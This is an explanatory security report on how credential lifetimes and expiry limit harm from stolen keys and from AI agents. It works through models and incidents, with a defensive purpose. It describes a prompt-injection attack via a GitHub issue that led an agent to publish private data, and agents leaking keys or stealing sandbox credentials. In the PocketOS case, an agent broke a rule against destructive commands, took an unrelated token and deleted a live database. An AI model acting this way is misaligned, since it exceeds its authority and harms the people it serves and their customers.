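npm began to offer trusted publishing in July 2025, but it has taken much longer to get rid of the older tokens. In GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company cited token abuse and self-replicating malware as reasons to restrict them. It planned a lifetime of seven days for the tokens that developers create by hand. The rules in GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) were looser: seven days became the default for tokens that can publish, and 90 days the maximum. Previously there had been no maximum. GitHub acknowledged that replacing tokens frequently can be difficult for automated jobs.

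On 9 December 2025, npm revoked all of its older "classic" tokens. According to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), a developer who runs `npm login` now gets a two-hour session and must log in again to publish after it ends. Publishing during the session also requires two-factor authentication, so a thief who copied only the session token should not be able to publish with it. But these sessions don't appear in npm's lists of tokens, so a developer looking there for a session to revoke won't find it.

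Automated jobs can't complete a 2FA prompt, so npm lets developers create tokens that bypass it. Until this summer, these tokens could also create other tokens, so a thief could have replaced a stolen token before it expired and kept access past the original expiry date. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced the end of that ability in July. GitHub also plans to stop these tokens from publishing directly, starting in January 2027. They will still be able to submit a new version, but a maintainer will have to approve it with 2FA.

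npm used to allow only one trusted-publishing configuration per package. This gave some maintainers who used separate build scripts for test and stable versions a practical reason to keep their old tokens. GitHub removed the restriction in September (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

Setting up trusted publishing doesn't disable a project's existing tokens. npm's *Trusted publishers* explains that the command-line tool tries trusted publishing first, then falls back to traditional tokens. Optimism recommends that maintainers also set each package to reject tokens, because a token on a maintainer's laptop could otherwise still be used to publish.

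GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) claims that the new credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". That seems too strong. According to Optimism, the publishing token lasts for minutes, and a malicious program running inside the job could presumably use it during that time.

### Proton Pass's agent tokens

Some credentials have an expiry date but are not short-lived. Proton Pass, a password manager, offers tokens specifically for AI agents and other automated programs. According to Proton's *agent command*, the developer must choose a lifetime of one day, one week, one month, three months, six months or one year. Even the one-day token would last more than 23 hours longer than the 20-minute migration needs, and a one-year token is a persistent key for most practical purposes.

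Proton also lets the developer limit the agent to one vault, or to a single item in it, and the default role is read-only. Each time the agent reads an item, it has to give a reason of up to 300 characters, which Proton stores in a log for the developer. A hijacked agent could invent a reason, but the log would still show which password it had read.

Proton's tokens are also easier to cancel than credentials for which a service checks only the expiry date. Deleting the agent ends its access immediately. Renewing the agent's token creates a new one and immediately disables the old one, including any stolen copies. The developer then has to give the new token to the agent, whereas AWS's tools fetch new credentials automatically.

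### Lifetimes and limits as of October 2026

| Credential | Lifetime | Renewal | Absolute limit | Early revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `aws login` credentials | 15 minutes | Automatic, with a refresh token | End of the session, after at most 12 hours | A password change or loss of permission stops renewal; credentials already issued may work for up to 15 minutes |
| GitHub Actions job token | Until the job finishes | Automatic on customers' own machines | 6 hours on GitHub's machines, 24 hours on customers' own | Expires when the job finishes |
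| PyPI trusted-publishing token | 15 minutes | The build job makes a new exchange | 15 minutes per token | Removing the registration prevents new tokens |
| npm login session | 2 hours | The developer logs in again | 2 hours | Not in npm's token lists |
| npm token that can publish | 7 days by default | The developer creates a new token | 90 days per token | The owner deletes it; it also loses access when the owner does |
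| Proton Pass agent token | 1 day to 1 year | The developer issues a replacement | 1 year per token | Deletion or renewal disables it immediately |

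## How much harm does expiry prevent compared with a persistent key?

How much an expiry date helps against theft depends on how soon it comes, which could be 15 minutes or a year, and on how quickly the owner would otherwise have cancelled the credential. If a thief copies a credential with time *R* left before it expires, and somebody revokes it after a delay *D*, the thief can use it for the smaller of *R* and *D*.

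Suppose the database password for the migration expires at 14:30 and a thief copies it at 14:10. If the developer discovers the theft at 09:00 the next day, expiry has cut the thief's access from almost 19 hours to 20 minutes. If the developer discovers it at 14:15 and revokes the password at once, the thief has had five minutes of access and expiry has made no difference. This calculation covers theft, not harm done by the agent itself.

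### Average time available to a thief

The simplest assumption is that a theft is equally likely at any moment of the credential's lifetime, *T*. The remaining life, *R*, is then equally likely to be any value between zero and *T*.

If the owner takes at least *T* to revoke the credential, expiry always comes first, and the thief has *T*/2 on average. The calculation is a little longer if *D* is shorter than *T*. With probability *D*/*T*, the credential has less than *D* left, so it expires before the owner acts, after *D*/2 on average. Otherwise it lasts until the owner revokes it, and the thief has the whole of *D*. The mean is therefore

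(*D*/*T*) × (*D*/2) + (1 − *D*/*T*) × *D* = *D* − *D*²/(2*T*).

The formula also assumes that the thief can't renew the credential or steal the next one. The table applies the formula to an owner who takes 21 days to revoke the credential and to one who takes an hour.

| Lifetime of the credential | Thief's average time if *D* = 21 days | Thief's average time if *D* = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
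| 12 hours | 6 hours | 57.5 minutes |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | Just under 1 hour |
| 90 days | 18.6 days | Just under 1 hour |
| No expiry | 21 days | 1 hour |

For the owner who is slow to revoke a stolen key, replacing a persistent key with a 15-minute credential cuts the time a thief has access by a factor of about 4,000, and a 12-hour credential cuts it by a factor of 84. A 90-day token, the longest that npm allows for publishing, cuts it by only 12%. For the quick owner, a 12-hour credential shortens the thief's access by two and a half minutes. Expiry does little if it comes long after the owner would have revoked access anyway.

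These are averages, and some thieves will have access for longer. Malware that watches the credential file and copies each new credential as it arrives can use it for nearly its full lifetime, twice the average. A thief who also has the refresh token can keep access for the whole login session.

### Three weeks with METR's key

The 21 days in the table come from a real theft described by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet behind a Google login, but a fault in the AI-written application silently turned the login check off. An attacker found the server and asked an agent there for the key it used to call its AI model, and the agent gave it.

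The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR says it was slow to notice because heavy use looked normal. Its staff regularly ran large evaluations and had grown used to strange error messages. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

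If the attacker spent the credits at a steady rate, the loss was about $28,600 a day. At that rate, 7.5 minutes of access would have cost about $150 and six hours about $7,100. These figures assume that the attacker copied the key and did not return. But the attacker also added an SSH key to the server, so they could presumably have logged back in and copied each new credential. A shorter credential lifetime might therefore have saved much less, or nothing, until METR shut the server down.

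METR has since shortened its credentials' lifetimes. It has also begun to monitor for unusual use of keys, which shortens *D* and would have helped even with the attacker still on the server.

A thief can also do a lot of damage when *D* is short. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that, according to three developers in Mexico, somebody used their key for Google's Gemini models over two days and ran up about 455 times their usual monthly cost. At a steady rate, six hours of that use would have cost about $10,000, and 7.5 minutes a little over $200. A 12-hour credential would still have left a large bill for a small company.

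### How long owners take to revoke

Many leaked credentials keep working for much longer than three weeks. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026, according to *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a Help Net Security article that GitGuardian sponsored. For the ones that still worked, *D* is already more than three years. With *D* that long, even a one-year token would limit a thief to six months of access on average.

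Some of the owners may never have learned of the leak, but even owners who know about a theft don't always respond quickly. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes an attack in mid-May 2026 in which somebody used secrets stolen from Microsoft's build jobs to publish malicious Python packages. The packages were soon removed, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, and the same attacker then seems to have used them to compromise 73 more of the company's repositories. Credentials that expired with each build job would have been useless for the later attack, provided the attacker had no other way in.

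A team that replaces a key without knowing which applications depend on it can cause an outage, according to GitGuardian's article. That risk gives owners a reason to delay revoking a key, particularly when they only suspect a theft. If a tool replaces its credentials every 15 minutes, its owners already know that its applications can cope with a new one.

### Whether an attack can finish in time

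Averages are less useful when the harm comes all at once. If a thief needs ten minutes to find and copy the customer table, eight minutes of access may get them nothing. Let *a* be the time an attack needs after the theft, and suppose the owner doesn't revoke the credential during it. The attack succeeds if the credential has at least *a* left, which has probability

1 − *a*/*T* if *a* is less than *T*, and zero otherwise.

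| Time the attack needs | 15-minute credential | 12-hour credential | Persistent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 hours | 0% | 75% | 100% |

Both times come from attacks in autumn 2026. The reports of both attacks mention ARTEX, a program that directs a group of language-model agents to break into computer systems with little human help. Its developer released it in July and said it was for authorised security tests. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals and other attackers were using it no later than August.

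On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) disclosed that attackers had used ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets that applications use to identify themselves to other services. In one case, an agent found such a secret, signed in with it, and was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing keys and passwords, five minutes after the search began. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but according to Help Net Security, it had corrected the mistake about 28 seconds later.

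The case is well documented, but it is only one case, and Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that five minutes is not an average. There is also some doubt that the tool was ARTEX, because Cybersecurity360's *Artex* points out that Microsoft attributes this theft only to agentic software in general. More importantly for the calculation, the five minutes include the search. The agent held the secret for less than that before data began to leave, so 67% is probably too low for an attack of this kind. If the attack needed only two and a half minutes, its chance of succeeding against a 15-minute credential would be 83%.

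Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* describes a second fast case. Attackers using a similar program queried an internet provider's subscriber records seven minutes after the first sign of them that Microsoft found. If *a* is seven minutes, a 15-minute credential would fail to stop them slightly more than half the time.

The three-hour figure is an upper limit. The FBI's alert, dated 13 November, reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and warns that this leaves defenders little time to respond. The alert probably doesn't independently confirm Microsoft's findings, because The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* reports the same figure from Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise*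 (2026), which came out three weeks earlier. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes one of those intrusions, in which the attackers began by guessing passwords, so part of the three hours had passed before they held any credential.

A 12-hour credential therefore offers little protection against either kind of attack. A 15-minute credential should stop an attack that takes hours, unless the attackers can get another credential along the way, but it may not stop an agent that goes directly to the data.

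### Secrets in old code

The model assumes that the credential still works when the thief gets it. That assumption fits theft by malware on a developer's laptop, but it understates the benefit of expiry for secrets in public code, which a thief may find much later. If a developer accidentally publishes a 15-minute credential at 14:00, anyone who finds it at 15:00 can't use it. The secret in Microsoft's case was still valid when the agent found it.

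Deleting a secret from the code doesn't help much, because Git, the program most developers use to track changes, keeps the earlier versions. GitGuardian tested this by planting nine credentials in a simulated repository and running a version of ARTEX on it. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including an AWS key that the next change had removed. It began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention them. The model refused to use what it found, so the test shows only how easily an agent can find old secrets.

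### Thefts from many machines at once

In 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The malicious code ran any AI command-line tools it found on a developer's machine and had them search for secrets. Ganesan counted 2,349 stolen credentials from 1,079 machines, while Microsoft reported about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims. The counts may differ because one victim can own many machines. Neither count measures how many of the credentials still worked.

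If all 2,349 stolen credentials had been valid, each at a random point in a 12-hour lifetime, about 2,150 would still have worked an hour after the theft, and about half after six hours. With 15-minute lifetimes, none would have worked 15 minutes after the theft. With persistent keys, the thieves would have had time to sort through them while more than a thousand developers each found out that they had something to revoke.

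Google's researchers found a server holding more than 23,800 stolen secrets, with a dashboard for checking and managing them in real time, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Such a collection is worth much less if its contents expire within minutes. However, the security research group Unit 42 reports in Smith's *AI Token Jacking* that criminals start using stolen AI keys in unofficial resale services within minutes of obtaining them.

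The Shai-Hulud worm left even less time between theft and use, because it spread automatically. If it needs 30 seconds to publish an infected package, it has a 97% chance of finishing before a token with a 15-minute lifetime expires. But when tokens are short-lived, fewer machines hold a valid one when the worm arrives. If a developer publishes once a month and logs in for two hours to do so, the worm has about one chance in 360 of arriving during the session, whereas a persistent token would be there at any time.

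Expiry could decide whether an outbreak spreads. If every stolen token led to 50 more infected publishers, persistent tokens would let a worm multiply rapidly. If expiry left a valid token on only one machine in 360, each infection would lead to about 0.14 more, and the outbreak would die out, provided the worm couldn't stay on a machine until the developer next logged in. These numbers are invented for illustration.

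### When the thief can get another credential

A thief who keeps control of the machine that receives the credentials can collect new ones as the old ones expire. Expiry then limits how long each stolen credential works, but the thief has access until the owner removes the thief from the machine.

This makes the theft from Salesloft Drift, a marketing service with an AI chat agent, harder to judge than it looks. This account comes from Okta, which sells identity software, including products for managing agents' access. Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and from there reached the Amazon cloud systems that ran Drift. They stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts with other companies, such as Salesforce. In August they used the tokens, many of which were months old, to take data from more than 700 organisations.

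Okta blames the tokens' long lives. Expiry would have helped if the attackers had taken tokens in June and used them in August with no way of replacing them. But Drift had to stay connected to its customers' accounts for months, so it needed a way to renew its access. Attackers inside its systems might have stolen the refresh tokens too, or waited and taken new access tokens. The customers were also badly placed to respond, because the tokens that gave access to their data were stolen from another company. Rivest made a similar complaint about revocation lists.

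A thief can also use temporary credentials to get permanent ones. Microsoft (2026) analysed malicious npm packages that ask Amazon's servers for the temporary credentials meant for legitimate programs on the same machine. The packages can then use these credentials to list and read the secrets stored in the victim's AWS account, across more than 16 regions. If those secrets include a database password, the thief can keep using it after the temporary credentials expire. The FBI's list of ARTEX techniques includes a related method, in which attackers add their own credentials to an existing application.

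### How common persistent keys are in agent tools

Many connections between agents and other services still depend on fixed keys. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A developer who wants an agent to read an issue tracker, for example, can install an MCP server, a program that passes the agent's requests to the tracker. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

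The analysis counted published programs, so a server that nobody uses had the same weight as one with thousands of users. It also can't show how long each key lasts. Some services put an expiry date on personal access tokens, and a developer can replace an API key every week. The figures show how many servers were designed around a fixed secret, which is probably somewhat more than the number whose users keep one for years.

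GitGuardian scans public code changes on GitHub for leaked secrets. It found 28.65 million new ones in 2025, up 34% on the year before, and leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. In GitGuardian's retest, 64% were valid, but the retest covered only secrets that had already proved valid once.

Saved approvals can also leak credentials. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks to run a command, the developer can choose an option that means "yes, and don't ask again". The agent then saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password typed into it, so an approval with no time limit also leaves a lasting copy of the credential. Apiiro, another security company, found public copies of this file in 103,617 GitHub repositories, of which 1,994, or about 2%, exposed secrets. Cybernews'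 *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* adds that common scanning programs often miss passwords stored this way because they look for the distinctive formats of API keys.

GitGuardian and Apiiro sell products that address the problem they are measuring, so they have a reason to lead with the largest number, even if their counts are accurate. The 28.65 million secrets include many that are unrelated to agents and many that may never have worked. None of these studies shows what share of agents use persistent keys, because researchers can't easily see inside private repositories or developers' laptops.

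### The case for a persistent key

Persistent keys are common partly because they are convenient for unattended work. An agent that monitors a service around the clock with 15-minute credentials needs 35,040 renewals a year. If one in 10,000 fails even after retries, the agent stops three or four times a year, possibly in the middle of the night. A persistent key needs no renewals and keeps working when the server that issues new credentials is down.

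The alternatives are also awkward for agents on developers' own machines. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a key held in secure hardware, require a person to confirm each use, for example by touching a sensor. Ganesan adds that laptops are poorly suited to the systems that let cloud programs prove their identity without a stored secret. A developer who wants an agent to work unattended on a laptop may therefore have to store some lasting secret, even if the agent uses it only to fetch short-lived credentials.

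If the owner can revoke a key quickly, a persistent key adds little risk. With *D* at five minutes, a thief has on average five minutes with a persistent key and four minutes and ten seconds with a 15-minute credential. Okta reports that some AI providers already detect stolen access automatically, log out the affected users and remove their payment cards to limit the damage. GitHub's scanner searches public repositories for leaked secrets and alerts the owner, although Infobae notes that the owner still has to invalidate the secret.

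Narrow scope reduces the harm further. A persistent key that can only read tomorrow's weather forecast isn't worth much to a thief, and requiring a daily login to protect it would waste the developer's time. METR's key was narrow in one respect. It worked only for publicly available models, and METR believes the thief obtained no sensitive information in three weeks. But nobody could cap spending on the key, and METR didn't notice the theft quickly. Anyone who chooses a persistent key because they expect to revoke it within minutes needs an alert when somebody else uses it.

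## What can go wrong while access is open?

An alert that reports when somebody else uses a key won't go off if the developer's own agent does the damage during the 30-minute migration, because the agent connects from the expected machine with a valid credential, whether it has been hijacked or has made a mistake. A time limit may still reduce the harm, but how much depends on whether the harm builds up over time or happens all at once.

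### Copying a table and deleting it

Suppose the customer table has three million rows, and instructions hidden in a bug report make the agent copy them to an outside address at 1,000 rows a second. If it starts when the window opens, it will have copied 1.8 million by 14:30. An agent that copies *r* rows a second from a table of *N* rows can copy the smaller of *rw* and *N* rows in a window of *w* seconds. Charges also build up for as long as access is open, and METR lost about $28,600 a day this way.

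Deleting the table might take ten seconds, and then all three million rows are gone.

| Access window | Rows the agent can copy | Rows the agent can delete |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 20 minutes | 1.2 million | 3 million |
| 30 minutes | 1.8 million | 3 million |
| 1 hour | 3 million | 3 million |
| 8 hours | 3 million | 3 million |

Even against copying, a shorter window helps only within a certain range. The agent needs 50 minutes to copy the whole table, so it could still do so if the window were cut from eight hours to one. The migration takes 20 minutes, and a window shorter than that would stop it before it finished. The developer could open a five-minute window and renew it three times, but the agent would still have 20 minutes in total. The renewals would help only if the developer checked the agent's activity before each one. If the agent could copy 100,000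 rows a second, it would have the whole table in 30 seconds, so a time limit would do no more against copying than against deletion.

A shorter window can make an accidental deletion less likely, but it can't reduce how much is deleted. Suppose, for illustration, that each command has a one in 10,000 chance of being a destructive mistake, and an agent runs 100 commands for a migration and another 50 to tidy up afterwards. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 1.5%. Closing the window when the migration finishes lowers it to about 1%. Any time limit that lets the migration finish leaves that 1%, because it comes from the migration's own commands.

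### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is a new way of causing an old problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with what Hardy calls "a nearly true story". It took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would put debugging information.

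The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. According to *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a retelling by the security company Semgrep, the compiler stored these in a system directory and so needed permission to write there. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to access those records could name the billing file as the place for debugging information, and the compiler would overwrite it.

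The operating system did check whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, and it had. A set of University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write to the user's files on the user's behalf and to the system's files on the system's behalf, and the check didn't distinguish between the two. A program is a confused deputy when somebody induces it to use its valid authority for them.

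A time limit would not have protected the billing file. Suppose Tymshare had let the compiler write to the system directory only while running a job. The user's request was part of a job, so it would have arrived while the permission was valid, and the system would have allowed the write.

Hardy concluded that systems needed capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes as unforgeable tickets, so that a user would have to supply authority for a file along with its name. Only one input to his compiler caused the trouble, but an agent can take instructions from any text it reads. Semgrep therefore expects agents to multiply the problem "at superhuman rates".

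### The GitHub demonstration

Ganesan's example of an agent that published the contents of private GitHub repositories came from a demonstration by the researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). They set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report or a request, on a public repository. In theirs, the researchers praised the game, regretted that its author wasn't better known, and asked the reader to look through all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* includes part of the text.

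They then played the part of the account's owner and asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model was running in Anthropic's desktop app and reached GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server. It read the issue and the private repositories, then opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) in the public repository. Anyone could now read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

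GitHub had no reason to refuse any of these requests. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server works on the user's account, and the owner of an account may read their own private repositories and propose changes to their own game. Even if GitHub had issued the server's token when the owner typed the request and set it to expire 15 minutes later, it would have accepted the same calls unless the agent was very slow. An agent with a 15-minute token can still meet the three conditions Willison lists for this kind of attack: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

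Somebody who steals a 15-minute token has to use it within 15 minutes, but an attacker who puts malicious instructions in a repository issue can wait months for an agent to read them. The agent will normally have a valid credential then, because it needs one to read the issues.

The user had a chance to stop the attack, because the desktop app asks for confirmation of each call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers who check each action carefully can avoid the problem. The researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow" instead, though they give no figures. If that choice expired after half an hour, the app would start asking again, but the agent could have read the issue and published the data well before then.

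Invariant Labs' demonstration shows that the attack can work with valid access and an MCP server that nobody has tampered with. It was a single success with a model from May 2025, so it can't establish how often current models would follow instructions in such an issue. Invariant Labs was also promoting its own security tools.

### Stealing credentials from a running agent

In that demonstration, the attacker never saw the token. But an attacker who can run code where the agent runs may also be able to take its credentials and use them without the agent.

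Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running agents. Each agent, or each tool that an agent uses to run code or browse the web, gets its own small, isolated virtual machine. If the customer attaches a role (a set of AWS permissions), AWS delivers temporary credentials for that role into the virtual machine. BeyondTrust, which sells access-control software, found in its report *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* that any code running in the machine can read these credentials.

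In two of the four kinds of environment that BeyondTrust examined, an attacker with one permission in the customer's AWS account could run commands alongside the agent and collect the credentials. These commands never passed through the language model, so the agent's instructions and safety filters could not stop them. The attacker could then do anything the role allowed, so the damage depended on which permissions the customer had given that role.

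That route requires existing access to the customer's account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that other BeyondTrust research found a route that an outsider might use. An AWS helper program for installing Python packages didn't check package names strictly enough, so an attacker could write a name that made the sandbox run a command. The researchers used this to read the role's temporary credentials. The name could come from a file in an untrusted repository or other material that the agent processed. The attack worked only if the customer had a vulnerable version and had attached a role to the sandbox.

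*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that AWS tightened the check in April 2026, but that the researcher, Sergio Garcia, found a way around it. AWS released a second fix in July. Its security bulletin (AWS, 2026) tells customers who can't install that fix not to pass untrusted or model-generated names to the helper. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that another company, Zenity Labs, had separately found that a single prompt could expose an agent's temporary credentials in earlier versions of AgentCore.

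BeyondTrust says the sandbox's isolation held, but AWS had delivered the credentials inside it, so code running there could read them without breaking out. An attacker who can keep running code in the sandbox can read each new set of credentials as it arrives, just as a thief who controls a developer's machine can.

### PocketOS's deleted database

On 24 April 2026, with no attacker involved, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage their bookings. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for tests. It came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit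 of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do so, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request that deleted the volume holding the live database.

Crane says this took nine seconds. Other reports, such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, repeat his figure, and Railway confirms the request but doesn't say how long it took. It's unclear whether the nine seconds include the search for the token. Either way, no practical access window is short enough to prevent a deletion that takes one request.

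PocketOS and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane, who created it to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. According to Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, tokens came in several levels, the narrowest of which could be limited to one environment of one project, and this token had the broadest, which covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both companies agree that a token made for managing web addresses could also delete a live database.

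Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) adds that the token was long-lived, so expiry could have prevented this deletion. If the token had expired an hour after Crane finished with the web addresses, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it in that file. But Railway would still have accepted the request if the agent had held a 30-minute token with the same account-wide scope for its work in staging.

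An agent can also find and use a login that hasn't expired. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a laptop already signed in to AWS. The agent needed details of the company's AWS systems, so it used that login. The post promotes a security product and the story is hard to check, but it fits Ganesan's observation that agents inherit whatever credentials are available.

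The instructions for PocketOS's agent included a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. But the rule didn't stop the deletion, and Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

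At the time, the deletion looked irreversible. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a database to the same kind of request, and a Railway employee had called that deletion immediate and permanent in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum. Crane's volume had its own backups, but they seemed to be gone too. Crane restored a copy that was three months old and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails, while renters were arriving to collect their cars.

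Railway eventually recovered the data, as Crane announced in a 27 April post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. An agent can still send the same request in a moment, but the customer now has two days to notice and cancel it. Whether a single action is reversible can therefore depend on the service that carries it out, and the service can change that without shortening anyone's access.

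Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. He goes too far when he claims that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, an agent used the fixed set of tools in GitHub's MCP server to publish private data.

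### The dispute over 1Password's approvals

Users of 1Password have argued with the company over how much one approval should cover. In its command-line tool, `op`, one approval opens the whole account until the session ends. In a thread on the company's forum, *Security concern with allowing Terminal complete access to my 1P account*, a user called integralist described a script that needed one key. Integralist had moved their development keys into a separate vault, hoping to limit the approval to that vault, but it still covered everything. A malicious script in the same terminal could guess the names of other secrets and read them without another prompt.

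Scott, a 1Password employee, replied that this was a problem with compromised devices in general. He argued that malware that can run commands as the user can probably also reach the user's browser, other programs and the unlocked 1Password app, so an attacker would switch to another route if `op` released only one item at a time. He later acknowledged that the change would have "limited (but not zero)" value, but said that authenticating before every command would be a nuisance and that people would probably turn the restriction off whenever they had a longer script to run. He advised against using a machine that might be compromised.

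Another user, bahamas, wanted an option for the prompt to name the item, so that a colleague running a script could see which key it was about to read. Bahamas said that the problem with agents such as Claude Code is "more of making mistakes than actually having a compromised system", but that the main complaint was the confusing prompt.

Scott's argument about theft by malware is convincing when the malware can take over the user's other programs, but weaker when it is a crude script that tries `op`, gets nothing and stops. The users' argument is about error. Suppose the agent is meant to test the migration first but asks for the live database's password by mistake. If the developer has approved access to the whole account, the agent gets the password and nobody notices. If each item needs approval, a prompt naming the live database appears during what should be a test, and the developer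 can refuse. Advice about compromised machines doesn't help here, because the machine is working properly.

Either argument could apply to a hijacked agent. If the injected text only makes the agent ask `op` for a password it doesn't need, a prompt that names the item may expose the attack. If the text makes the agent run the attacker's code with the developer's privileges, Scott's objection applies again.

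Requiring approval for each item wouldn't limit the damage from every mistake, either. PocketOS's agent found its token in an ordinary file, where a password manager couldn't have required approval to use it. When the developer moves from the test to the real migration, the agent does need the live database's password. The developer sees the right name in the prompt and approves it, and the agent can then delete the customer table without another prompt from 1Password.

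## How can access or its effects continue after the window closes?

Once 1Password has given the agent the live database's password, ending the session doesn't take the password back. When the agent's half hour ends at 14:30, the tool rejects new requests, but it doesn't necessarily stop or undo earlier ones, or detect what they left behind.

### Work still running at the deadline

In sudo and 1Password, the time limit controls only when work may start, and 1Password's documentation gives no deadline for a running process to finish. If a window lasts *w* minutes and the longest command takes *L* minutes, changes can continue for almost *w* + *L* minutes after the approval. For example, a 20-minute migration that starts at 14:29, just before the window closes, will still be rewriting customer rows at 14:48.

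A developer who wants no changes after 14:30 has two options. The tool can refuse to start the migration after 14:10, which works only if the migration takes no more than the estimated 20 minutes. Or it can cut the connection at the deadline, as Boundary does, but this may leave the table half converted.

Letting the password expire may not stop a running job. A database normally checks a password only when a program connects, so a connection opened at 14:29 can outlast a password that expires at 14:30. Whoever closes the window has to look for open connections and background processes that started during it. Jobs waiting in a queue are easier to miss, because they don't yet appear in a list of running programs.

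### Lasting changes and copied data

Most changes are supposed to outlast the access that made them. If an agent has access until 14:30 to restructure a customer table, the new structure should remain after that. But mistakes also remain, and other programs start using the incorrect data. If the agent accidentally merges two customers' records, invoices start going to the wrong address and the nightly backup copies the error. A company that keeps seven nightly backups has about a week to notice the error before it overwrites the last clean backup.

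Copied data is harder to deal with, because there is nothing to restore. If a hijacked agent has sent 1.8 million rows to an outside address by 14:30, closing the window protects only the other 1.2 million. The developer can replace a copied password but not a customer's date of birth. The most useful thing to have then is a log of what the agent read and where it sent the data, so that the company knows whom to warn.

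An agent's changes can cause harm after its access ends if they later run under someone else's authority. Suppose the agent edits the script that deploys the company's software. The agent's access ends at 14:30, but the next morning the deployment service runs the altered script with its own valid credentials. A person should therefore review any code or configuration that the agent changed before another program runs it.

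### New accounts and other people's credentials

Unlike Kerberos service tickets, new accounts, keys and scheduled jobs usually don't expire with the access that created them. If the grant lets the agent create database users, a user it creates at 14:20 still exists after the window closes at 14:30, with its own password. Even when it isn't under attack, the agent might create an extra account because the first one lacked a permission, or schedule a nightly clean-up, and not mention either.

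An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant it to have, as PocketOS's agent did. A 30-minute limit on access to the customer table doesn't apply to those credentials.

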